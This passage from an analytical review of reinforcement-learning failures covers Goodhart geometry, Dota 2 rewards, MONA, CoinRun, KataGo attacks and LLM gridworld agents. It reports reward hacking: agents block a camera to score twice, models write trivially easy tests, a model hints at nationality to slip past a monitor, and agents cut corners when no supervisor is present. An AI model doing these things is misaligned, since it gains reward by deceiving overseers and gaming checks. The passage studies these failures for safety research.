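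This is consistent with the traffic results. The stronger models were better at writing the program described in the specification. A correct program also passes the visible tests, so cheating can at best match its visible score. At the ramp, however, proper driving reduced the agent's reward.

When Zhao and colleagues instead let the same agents keep revising their programs against the visible tests, the gap did not close, and the worst gaps often grew. Allowing more revisions is closer to strengthening the optimiser alone.

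The gap is an imperfect measure of hacking, however. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers, which is clearly a hack. But a program whose features work separately and fail together may be the best the agent could write. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, which mixes the two explanations the test should separate. They also found that for every tenfold increase in program size, the gap among the worst runs (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points. This finding is ambiguous too, because longer programs leave more room for both cheating and honest mistakes.

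### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In several of these experiments, optimising the proxy helped at first and did harm later. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

$F_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies in that direction.

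An untrained agent that acts at random starts inside the solid. Training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as this direction makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a face, it has stopped taking some action in some situation. It can't take that action any less often, so further training can only move it along the face, which may lower the true reward.

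Take a case in two dimensions. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and $\varphi$ the angle between the proxy and the line that points straight out through the face. Assume that the true reward leans to the same side as this line. For each unit of distance along the face, the proxy rises by $\sin\varphi$ and the true reward changes by

$$\sin(\varphi - \theta),$$

which is negative if $\theta$ is larger than $\varphi$. With $\theta = 45°$ and $\varphi = 30°$, each unit of distance inside the solid raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.71. Along the face, the proxy still rises by 0.5, but the true reward falls by 0.26. With a better proxy, at $\theta = 15°$, the true reward would go on rising by 0.26.

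An agent new to a game wastes most of its time, so dropping useless actions helps it both score points and play properly. Once it has dropped them, it can only score more by spending less time on proper play.

The agent usually hits several faces, one after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. In the two-dimensional picture, $\varphi$ shrinks each time the path turns, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall the longer optimisation continues.

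One study measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as a policy is optimised for a proxy. It computed 30,400 cases in small grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and randomly generated ones. It drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to make proxies at different distances from the true reward, then varied how strongly each policy favoured the best actions, from almost random to almost optimal. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the cases. Small falls were much more common than large ones, and proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger falls.

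That figure does not measure how often designers' rewards go wrong, because no designer chose these rewards. Karwowski and colleagues also computed the policies with a planning method that knows the rules of the environment, so none of their agents suffered from poor exploration. Their geometry has no local optima either, because a straight line leads uphill from any point in the solid to the best corner. But moving a little way along that line means playing the best strategy in a small share of episodes, and a learner cannot do that before it has discovered the strategy. The account explains how a faulty reward causes damage, but it does not cover the failures seen in Atari Tennis.

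The geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ (for a proxy scaled to length 1). In the example, the gain along the face is $\sin\varphi$, so the agent stops exactly when it reaches a face along which the true reward could fall.

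The rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule guards against the worst true reward that fits the known angle, and the actual one is usually more favourable. If the true reward in the example had leaned the other way, sliding along the face would have raised it by 0.97 per unit of distance. The rule would also be hard to apply in a long game, because the designer would have to know roughly how wrong the proxy is and estimate how often the agent visits each of a vast number of situations.

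### Reward and horizon in Dota 2

The Dota 2 project provides rarer evidence because the game is long and the researchers could measure both the shaped reward and the agent's skill. Berner and colleagues gave each of the five heroes on a team 5 points for a win, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks, 0.006 for each unit of gold and −1 for dying. They scaled down everything except the win as a match went on, so a barracks destroyed after 30 minutes earned only 1.3. They also subtracted the enemy's average reward. They modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee does not apply to them, so a strategy that collects points without winning could in principle have earned more reward than one that wins.

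A small experiment kept only the reward for winning and losing. The agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more practice than the agent with the shaped reward. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 0 for random play, about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights later in the match.

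One would expect slower progress from a reward that is sound but sparse. The experiment does not show which reward would have produced the better player in the end. It also changed the horizon, from 180 seconds of game time to an hour, so the reward was not the only difference. This was hard to avoid, because a win 45 minutes away counts for about 0.0000003 of its value with a horizon of 180 seconds, compared with nearly half with a horizon of an hour.

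In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with the 180-second horizon and kept training it with different horizons. Longer horizons, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tried, raised its win rate against its earlier self, with diminishing returns.

At one stage the agents kept all five heroes together in one of the three lanes that connect the two bases and fought whoever came. Berner and colleagues call this a large local optimum, with more reward in the short term but less in the long term because the team lost the resources of the other lanes. This suggests that an agent with a short horizon can miss such losses. The researchers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. A later comparison found that this had little benefit, so the penalty may not have been necessary.

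Weak agents also learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful monster worth killing, because they always lost to it, much as Tennis agents learned not to serve. Berner and colleagues randomised its health so that even a weak team sometimes won. This treats the avoidance as an exploration problem and leaves the reward unchanged.

In the project's second training run, agents began to use an item called Divine Rapier, and both their reward per episode and their skill rating fell. The fall in skill alone could have meant that the agents were exploiting the reward, but then their reward would have risen, so this was a failure of training. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too erratic to predict, because enemies can pick it up when its owner dies.

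The other accident suggests a small fault in the reward. A team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never produced the improvement.

The designers also varied how far teammates shared their rewards. Early in training, agents did best when each hero kept its own reward. Later, they learned fastest when half of it was shared. The designers ultimately wanted full sharing, since the team wins or loses as a whole. A reward further from their goal was therefore easier to learn from early in training, because it reflected each hero's own actions more clearly.

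### Shortening the horizon to prevent cheating

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, did the opposite of the Dota 2 team and shortened the horizon on purpose. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A MONA agent learns from the reward for its current step alone, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. To keep it from being hopelessly short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look useful for the future:

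$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval must rest on the overseer's own judgement and not on how things actually turn out.

The simplest test is Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and every other step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an honest agent scores once. An agent can cheat by first pushing a box in front of the camera, which lets it score twice. Within a limit of 50 steps, scoring twice earns at least $2 - 48 \times 0.01 = 1.52$ points and honest play earns less than 1, so the reward is misspecified and a better optimiser should cheat.

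Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon and found that agents with a long horizon blocked the camera. With good approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task as intended. When they added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, while those with somewhat longer horizons succeeded. With noisy approval, lengthening the horizon therefore fixed an optimisation failure at first, but lengthening it further led agents to exploit the faulty reward.

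Language models showed the same contrast. In one task, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to solve it. It earned reward if the tests were correct, and more if its code passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on independent tests. In another task, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summary. The task was designed so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, while the MONA model did not.

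A longer horizon makes an agent pursue more distant rewards, so whether it helps depends on whether those rewards reflect what the designers want. In Dota 2, the delayed rewards came from winning and controlling the map, which the designers wanted, so the agent played better when it took them into account. In Camera Dropbox, the delayed reward came from tampering with the camera, so a longer horizon did harm.

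The two projects are also similar in some ways, because the Dota 2 agent was short-sighted too, with a horizon of 180 seconds. Its points for gold and buildings reflected the designers' judgement of what helps to win later, and approval has the same role in MONA. Unlike MONA's agent, though, the Dota 2 agent earned its points from what actually happened in the game. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on actual outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job, the hints about nationality came back.

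MONA does not stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be hard or impossible to learn with MONA, and they do not recommend the method for current systems.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the box-pushing task. Heath confirmed the published result from the original work's released data, without repeating the full training. Agents cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval that a simple program had learned from examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the job properly in only 11.9% of episodes, against 99.9% with perfect approval. Most of these trials were run only once, and they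 used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may have been an optimisation failure.

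## Agents that learn a different goal from the one rewarded

Goal misgeneralisation, the third diagnosis, is not visible while the game stays the same as in training. Researchers therefore look for it by changing the levels a trained agent plays, without training it further.

### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so memorising button presses would not have helped.

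The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

A raw count of missed coins understates the problem, because an agent that ignores coins still bumps into some of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it died less often. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the visible coin somewhat more often than that, so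 it may have influenced them slightly.

On the training levels, running to the end earns the same reward as fetching the coin, just as dithering earned the same as racing in Boat Race. But a designer could see a boat dither during training, whereas the two CoinRun strategies produce the same moves until somebody moves the coin. On the altered levels, fetching the coin clearly earns more. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the problem from misspecification because an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores well, and theirs scored badly.

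The behaviour changed greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and a larger share helped further. The incentive to seek the coin was tiny. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident in 55% of those levels, it loses the reward in the other 45%, which lowers its average reward across all levels by 0.09 points out of 10.

When exceptions are rarer, the incentive may be too weak to matter. If the coin moves in one training level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses less than 0.05% of the reward, and training could easily stop that far short of the optimum. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this can happen when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the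 agent got. An agent that misses a displaced coin has a regret of up to 10 points on that level, however rare such levels are. In tests on small grid worlds, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on random levels, although they did not always find the policy the theory requires. These methods can only pick from levels their generator can produce, so someone still has to think of including levels where the coin moves.

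Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, started with an agent that had only seen coins on the right. Their program used unrewarded images from 50 altered levels to produce two candidate rewards that fitted the training data, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person then picked the first, which added one bit of information that the original training levels did not contain. After another 100,000 steps of training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

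### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other games. In the first, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. They then trained mice on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere within a region around the corner. Enlarging the region helped, but the mice still relied on location until the region was quite large. This seems at odds with the 2% result in CoinRun. The likely reason for the difference is that a few CoinRun levels had coins anywhere in the level, whereas the cheese never left its region, so heading for the upper right was always a good start.

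In a second maze game, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. This was an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish between those goals.

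The third game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and collecting all of them was good play. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected keys it could never use before it opened the last chests, which delayed its reward for no benefit. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, where the game displays the player's inventory. The agent had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the rewarded end. Collecting keys never earned a reward, unlike reaching the stepping stone in the earlier example of a designer who rewards progress, so the reward did not cause the problem.

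### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may also simply lose its skill, as a CoinRun agent would have if it walked into the first monster on an altered level. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), excludes such cases. It defines its subject as a failure of robustness in which the learned program competently pursues an undesired goal, one that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. A CoinRun agent that clears every obstacle on its way past the coin has kept its skill.

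Langosco and colleagues turned this into a calculation. For an observed path $\tau$ they compare two explanations. One treats the player as an "agent" pursuing some reward $R$ from a list of candidates, and the other treats it as a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed rule without any goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

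Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or rule. A policy counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

Suppose a player walks 15 squares in a straight line to a corner of a 20-by-20 grid. To explain the path by a goal, we have to pick one square out of 400, but we can then predict every move. Random moves would produce the same path with probability $4^{-15}$, about one in a billion, so the goal is by far the better explanation even after accounting for the choice among 400 squares.

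On such a grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was at work when paths led to the goal's old position, and about 7% when paths moved at random until they reached a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths with hand-written rules, so the result shows that the definition works on clear cases. The verdict depends on which possible goals and rules are listed, and listing them is hard in a large game. "Press right, and jump when something is in the way" is a very short rule, and it describes much of what the CoinRun agent does.

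No one knows how often agents misgeneralise this competently without a researcher arranging it. In the online exchange *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one participant concluded that such misgeneralisation requires unusual circumstances and is not the default. Another agreed about the systems of the time but expected more general and capable ones to be different.

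### Go programs that lose to a beginner's trick

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses the network to examine possible continuations. KataGo is trained to win, which is exactly what its designers want, so its goal is unlikely to be misspecified.

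Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

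The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested longer practice of this kind and two other repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer,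 in case the usual type of neural network caused the weakness.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| After practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| After more practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| After still more practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
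| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings, though the rings differed in shape. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when that version examined only 512 positions per move. The repairs did make attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, a fresh attacker won 81% of games when its opponent examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

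The CoinRun agent improved greatly when a small share of its training levels were altered, but it was then tested on the same kind of alteration. KataGo also learned to handle the attacks it had practised against. However, each new attacker was trained specifically to find a variation that KataGo had not met.

KataGo loses these games because it misjudges whether the ring is safe, which is a lack of skill in a rare type of position. For most of a losing game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. An agent that aims only to win could make the same mistake, so these losses don't show that KataGo learned a different goal.

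Whether KataGo's weakness is also an optimisation failure depends on which opponents the return is averaged over. Against copies of itself, which never try the trick, the weakness does not reduce KataGo's return. But Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably lead to play that no opponent can exploit, and by that standard KataGo's training was incomplete. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an equal that reasons in the same way discourages exploration and leaves the program in a local equilibrium. They reached this explanation partly by elimination, after the vision transformer had shown the same weakness, and have not tested it directly. If they are right, KataGo resembles the Tennis agents that never served, except that no opponent exploited its weakness until someone trained one to look for it.

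### A network that paces to think

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) studies an agent that sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, so the circling looks wasteful.

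The agent's network is recurrent, meaning that it carries its internal state from one step to the next, so every extra step gives it another round of computation. The researchers suspected that the agent paced to gain this extra computation, and they tested the idea by examining the network's internals.

Researchers trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the agent's future moves from the network's internal activity. The best probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When the researchers edited the activity so that the probe predicted a different direction, the box moved in that direction in about half of cases. In 82.5% of cases, they could make the box move in at least one alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level. The network therefore holds a plan that affects what the agent does.

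The plan tends to be worse than usual when a circle begins. Its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 51 at the start of circles and 68 at matched moments without one. It improved by 0.96 points a step during circles and 0.60 otherwise. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, before an irreversible mistake was likely.

Taufeeque and colleagues then let the network compute for extra rounds without moving. Six extra rounds at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When they replaced a circle that was about to begin with the same number of extra rounds, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also trained new agents that were penalised less for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agents did it instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent stalling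 stayed about the same. Some circles are probably accidents, though.

A rough calculation suggests that pacing increases the agent's return. If the agent ruins a level, it loses the 10 points for finishing, at least 1 point for a box, and 0.1 for every step until time runs out. With a limit of 120 steps and a typical solution of 30, that comes to about 20 points. Six steps of pacing lose 0.6 points, which the agent recovers if they save one level in 33. Six free rounds raised the success rate by 4.7%, or about one level in 21, in addition to whatever the agent gained from its own pacing.

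A perfect player would see the solution at once and never pace, so against the best conceivable policy the circles do count as a shortfall. For a network that can do only so much computation per step, they are good play. The return comparison has to set a strategy against what the same network could do instead. (The agent also circles after it has ruined a level, until time runs out. This gains it nothing, but by then there is little left to gain.)

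### Whether a trained policy has a goal at all

Saying that the CoinRun agent "learned to want the right-hand wall" may credit the network with too much. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner questions an even more common description, that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Turner points out that the learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led up to it. Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations leading up to the reward are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later finds out about the button, it decides whether to press it based on the motives it already has, which concern rubbish. And if it never presses the button during training, the learning algorithm can't reinforce pressing it.

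The CoinRun agent fits this account well because its input is only the screen and does not include the reward. Langosco and colleagues also found a mismatch between the two halves of its network, the critic and the actor. The critic estimates future reward, and training uses those estimates to improve the actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials, so the actor was not pursuing reward even as the critic estimated it.

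Those who disagree with Turner reply that strong optimisation should eventually favour policies that pursue reward, because any other aim, such as running right, sometimes earns less. More varied training and a better optimiser make it more likely that such an aim will be replaced. The 2% result supports part of this reply, since a difference of 0.09 points per level was enough to change the agent's behaviour.

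But it supports only the step from running right to fetching coins. Every coin gave 10 points in all of these levels, so an agent that pursues coins and one that pursues reward would score the same, and training would not favour either one. They would behave differently only if an agent could get reward without a coin, for example by tampering with the score, and it would have to discover that by exploring. The agents that blocked the camera in the box-pushing game did discover such a trick, but even they may not have been pursuing reward itself, because the goal "block the camera, then push both boxes" would produce the same behaviour.

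If an agent learned to pursue the reward signal itself, that could be another case of the same problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, because the signal matched what the designers wanted only during training. The paper adds that a faulty reward and a misgeneralised goal can occur in the same system.

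One way to test whether an agent is pursuing a particular goal is to provide that goal and see whether the agent stops working towards it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies this test to CoinRun. When the coin is placed directly in front of an agent trained only on coins at the far right, the agent still goes to the end of the level, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places no longer goes to the end, which is evidence that it had been going there for the coin. The test needs no access to the agent's network, but the experimenter has to guess the goal first.

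Researchers can base the guess on what they find inside the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the Sokoban network plans. Parts of its internal state, which they call path channels, store the direction a box will move from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and cuts them back where they meet obstacles. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Four independently trained networks had the same kind of structure.

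A plan that grows backwards from the marked squares is much better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's running. But the researchers in the 2024 study reported, with low confidence, that they found no sign of the network comparing several complete plans and picking the one with the highest value. Anyone who thinks that having a goal requires such a comparison can still doubt that the network has one. The plan is still enough for diagnosis, because researchers can read from the path channels where the network is about to push a box and check whether the designer wants it there.

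Neither test can show that a game-playing network of this kind pursues reward itself, because a frozen network that never observes its reward can at most pursue things on the screen that used to accompany it. For a test to distinguish these two goals, the agent would need to have some information about how its reward is calculated, as language models sometimes do.

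## Language models as game players

Unlike an untrained network, a language model has already learned from text about mazes, race tracks and Pokémon, and it can often manage a game it was not trained to play. Software called a harness passes the state of the game to the model as text or images and carries out the moves the model chooses.

A faulty reward can cause a language model to play badly only if the model is trained on it or told about it. In zero-shot play, where the model gets no training on the game, the game's reward may have no influence on its moves. If it has none, a bad strategy is not reward hacking, even if it looks exactly like it.

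### Boat Race in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns the safety gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text games. The prompt shows the grid as rows of characters and gives the symbol the model controls, the four moves it can make, and its observations and actions from the last few steps. The prompt doesn't mention a goal or a reward.

In Boat Race, completing laps and stepping on and off one arrow both earn half a point a step. Çağatan and Zhao cut the episodes to 50 steps, so either strategy earns at most 25 points. A boat that completes laps throughout scores 50 on the hidden measure of progress, and one that goes back and forth scores about 0. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models, then retested one after telling it to complete laps.

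| Model | Reward (at most 25) | Hidden score (at most 50) | Arrows entered correctly (at most 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 | 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 25 |

The last column follows from the reward, which subtracts 1 point for each step and adds 3 for each correctly entered arrow. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the highest possible reward at about 50, based on the original paper. That is right for the original 100-step episodes, but it is twice the maximum for 50-step episodes.

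GPT-5-mini played badly, although its play has been described as an exploit. In the illustrated episode, the model moved around until step 36 and then stepped on and off the same arrow until the end, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Those last 14 steps earned about 7 points, as much as racing would have. Looping from the start would have earned 25, so GPT-5-mini's average of 9.43 means that it wasted many of its moves. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was the stronger player on both measures, earning more reward and making more progress.

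An instruction to complete laps raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score by 31 points and its reward by 27, which supports the same reading. If the model had already been exploiting the reward, it would have had little reward left to gain. Before the instruction, it had entered only 10 arrows correctly in 50 steps, a poor result for any strategy. Çağatan and Zhao stress that the instructed model still fell short of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no instructions, and conclude that an unclear task was not the main problem. That seems right, but the remaining gap between the two models is one of skill.

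However, GPT-5-mini earned slightly more reward than the instructed model while making much less progress, a pattern that partial looping would produce. More thinking also seems to have helped it, since its hidden score rose to 21.2 at the highest effort setting.

A good hidden score can be just as misleading. In another gridworld, the agent may run into a square that switches it off, and the hidden measure rewards it for not interfering. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 there, close to the maximum. It had mistaken the square's symbol for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that the item "must have been picked up".

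### Training on the reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, the Qwen2.5 family at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the reward itself. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. In their set-up the model plays from the same starting position four times. If the returns are $R_1$ to $R_4$, attempt $i$ gets the score

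$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_4)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_4)}.$$

Training makes the moves in attempts with a positive score more likely and those in attempts with a negative score less likely. This method does not need the separate network that algorithms such as A2C use to estimate values.

Suppose three attempts earn 25 points and one earns 22. The three better ones score 0.58 each and the worse one −1.73. If all four earn 25, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. That is obvious when the four attempts are identical, but it is just as true if three of them went back and forth and the fourth completed laps. (A weak penalty for drifting away from the original model still applies.)

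Dividing by the standard deviation also exaggerates small differences. Three equal attempts and one worse one always get normalised scores of 0.58 and −1.73, whether the gap is 3 points or 30. Going back and forth takes two alternating moves, while a lap requires turning four corners. If the model hits the wall twice in one attempt at lapping and earns 22, while three attempts at going back and forth without mistakes earn 25 each, training discourages lapping as strongly as if it had earned far less. This could tip the model towards going back and forth, even though the two strategies earn the same when played well.

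Before training, the four models averaged between −24 and −36 points in Boat Race. All four learned to step back and forth on one arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters their reward reached about 22 and their hidden score ended near 0. (The 14-billion run stopped before it had fully converged.)

Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure. In their account, the model is competent enough to find the nearest source of reward at once, so it settles there and never tries the "globally optimal" policy of completing laps. This would make sense if the maximum reward were 50, but it is 25, and the trained models already scored 22. They wasted about two steps per episode and could have gained the last 3 points by looping more cleanly. Completing laps would not have earned them more than a clean loop.

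The objective is therefore at fault, according to the return comparison. Exploration may explain why the models found the loop first, as it may for the agents Leike and colleagues trained. It doesn't explain why the models stayed there, because leaving earns no more reward.

Çağatan and Zhao also point to credit assignment, noting that a model that completes most of a lap gets about the same signal as one that loops from the start. That is true, but the two also earn the same reward on each move, so assigning credit move by move could not distinguish them. A better test of their explanation would be to deduct a few points for backing off an arrow, which makes laps the best strategy, and train again. If the models still looped, poor exploration would be a likely cause.

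### Remedies that could not have worked

They tried several remedies, including GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares different actions taken from the same situation. They wrote a prompt that urged the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. They lengthened the record of recent steps from 2 to 10 so the model could notice when it repeated itself. They also added an entropy bonus, which had no effect on the bad strategies at a weight of 0.01 and made the model's output nonsensical at 0.1.

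Most of these tests used another game, Absent Supervisor. The agent can reach a goal worth 50 points by a short path across a punishment square or by a longer path around it. The hidden measure always deducts 30 points for crossing the square, but the reward deducts them only if a supervisor is present, in about half of the episodes. The reward is therefore misspecified, since an unsupervised agent earns more by crossing.

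When given the exploration prompt, the model explored more at first and then settled on the same shortcut. This is to be expected, because an agent that explores thoroughly will find that the shortcut yields more reward when nobody is watching. The failure of these remedies is little evidence of how hard exploration problems are to fix, since better exploration would not have removed the incentive to take the shortcut.

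The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, appears to have found the safe path, although Çağatan and Zhao write that the models never discovered it. The model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that always crossed the square would lose 15 points on average and could not earn a reward above 35, so the model must have gone around the square in many of the supervised episodes. The 15-point gap between its reward and hidden score matches that of an agent that crossed every time the supervisor was away.

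Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs ended at about 25 and 10, also a gap of 15. The larger model apparently learned to avoid punishment, which raised both measures equally. More capable training removed crossing under supervision, which was a failure to optimise, but crossing without supervision, which came from a misspecified reward, remained.

### Dying early to save points

Island Navigation is a much clearer case of optimisation failure. The agent must reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. It loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters the water. GPT-5-mini averaged 45.98 points without any training on the game. The smaller models walked into the water and continued to do so after GRPO training.

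Çağatan and Zhao found that these models had mistaken the water for the goal. The reward then reinforced the mistake, because a model that drowns after two steps loses 2 points, while one that wanders for the whole episode loses 50. In a group of four attempts where one drowns and three wander, the drowning attempt gets a normalised score of 1.73, so drowning becomes more likely. Once all four attempts drown equally fast, the model learns nothing more from the group.

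Suppose a model can either drown at once for −2 or look for the goal. If it finds the goal with probability $p$, it earns about 46 points, and otherwise it wanders for 50 steps. Looking for the goal is better on average only if

$$46p - 50(1-p) > -2,$$

that is, if $p$ is above one half. A beginner that finds the goal in a third of its attempts would do better to drown, although a competent player would earn about 48 points more than it does.

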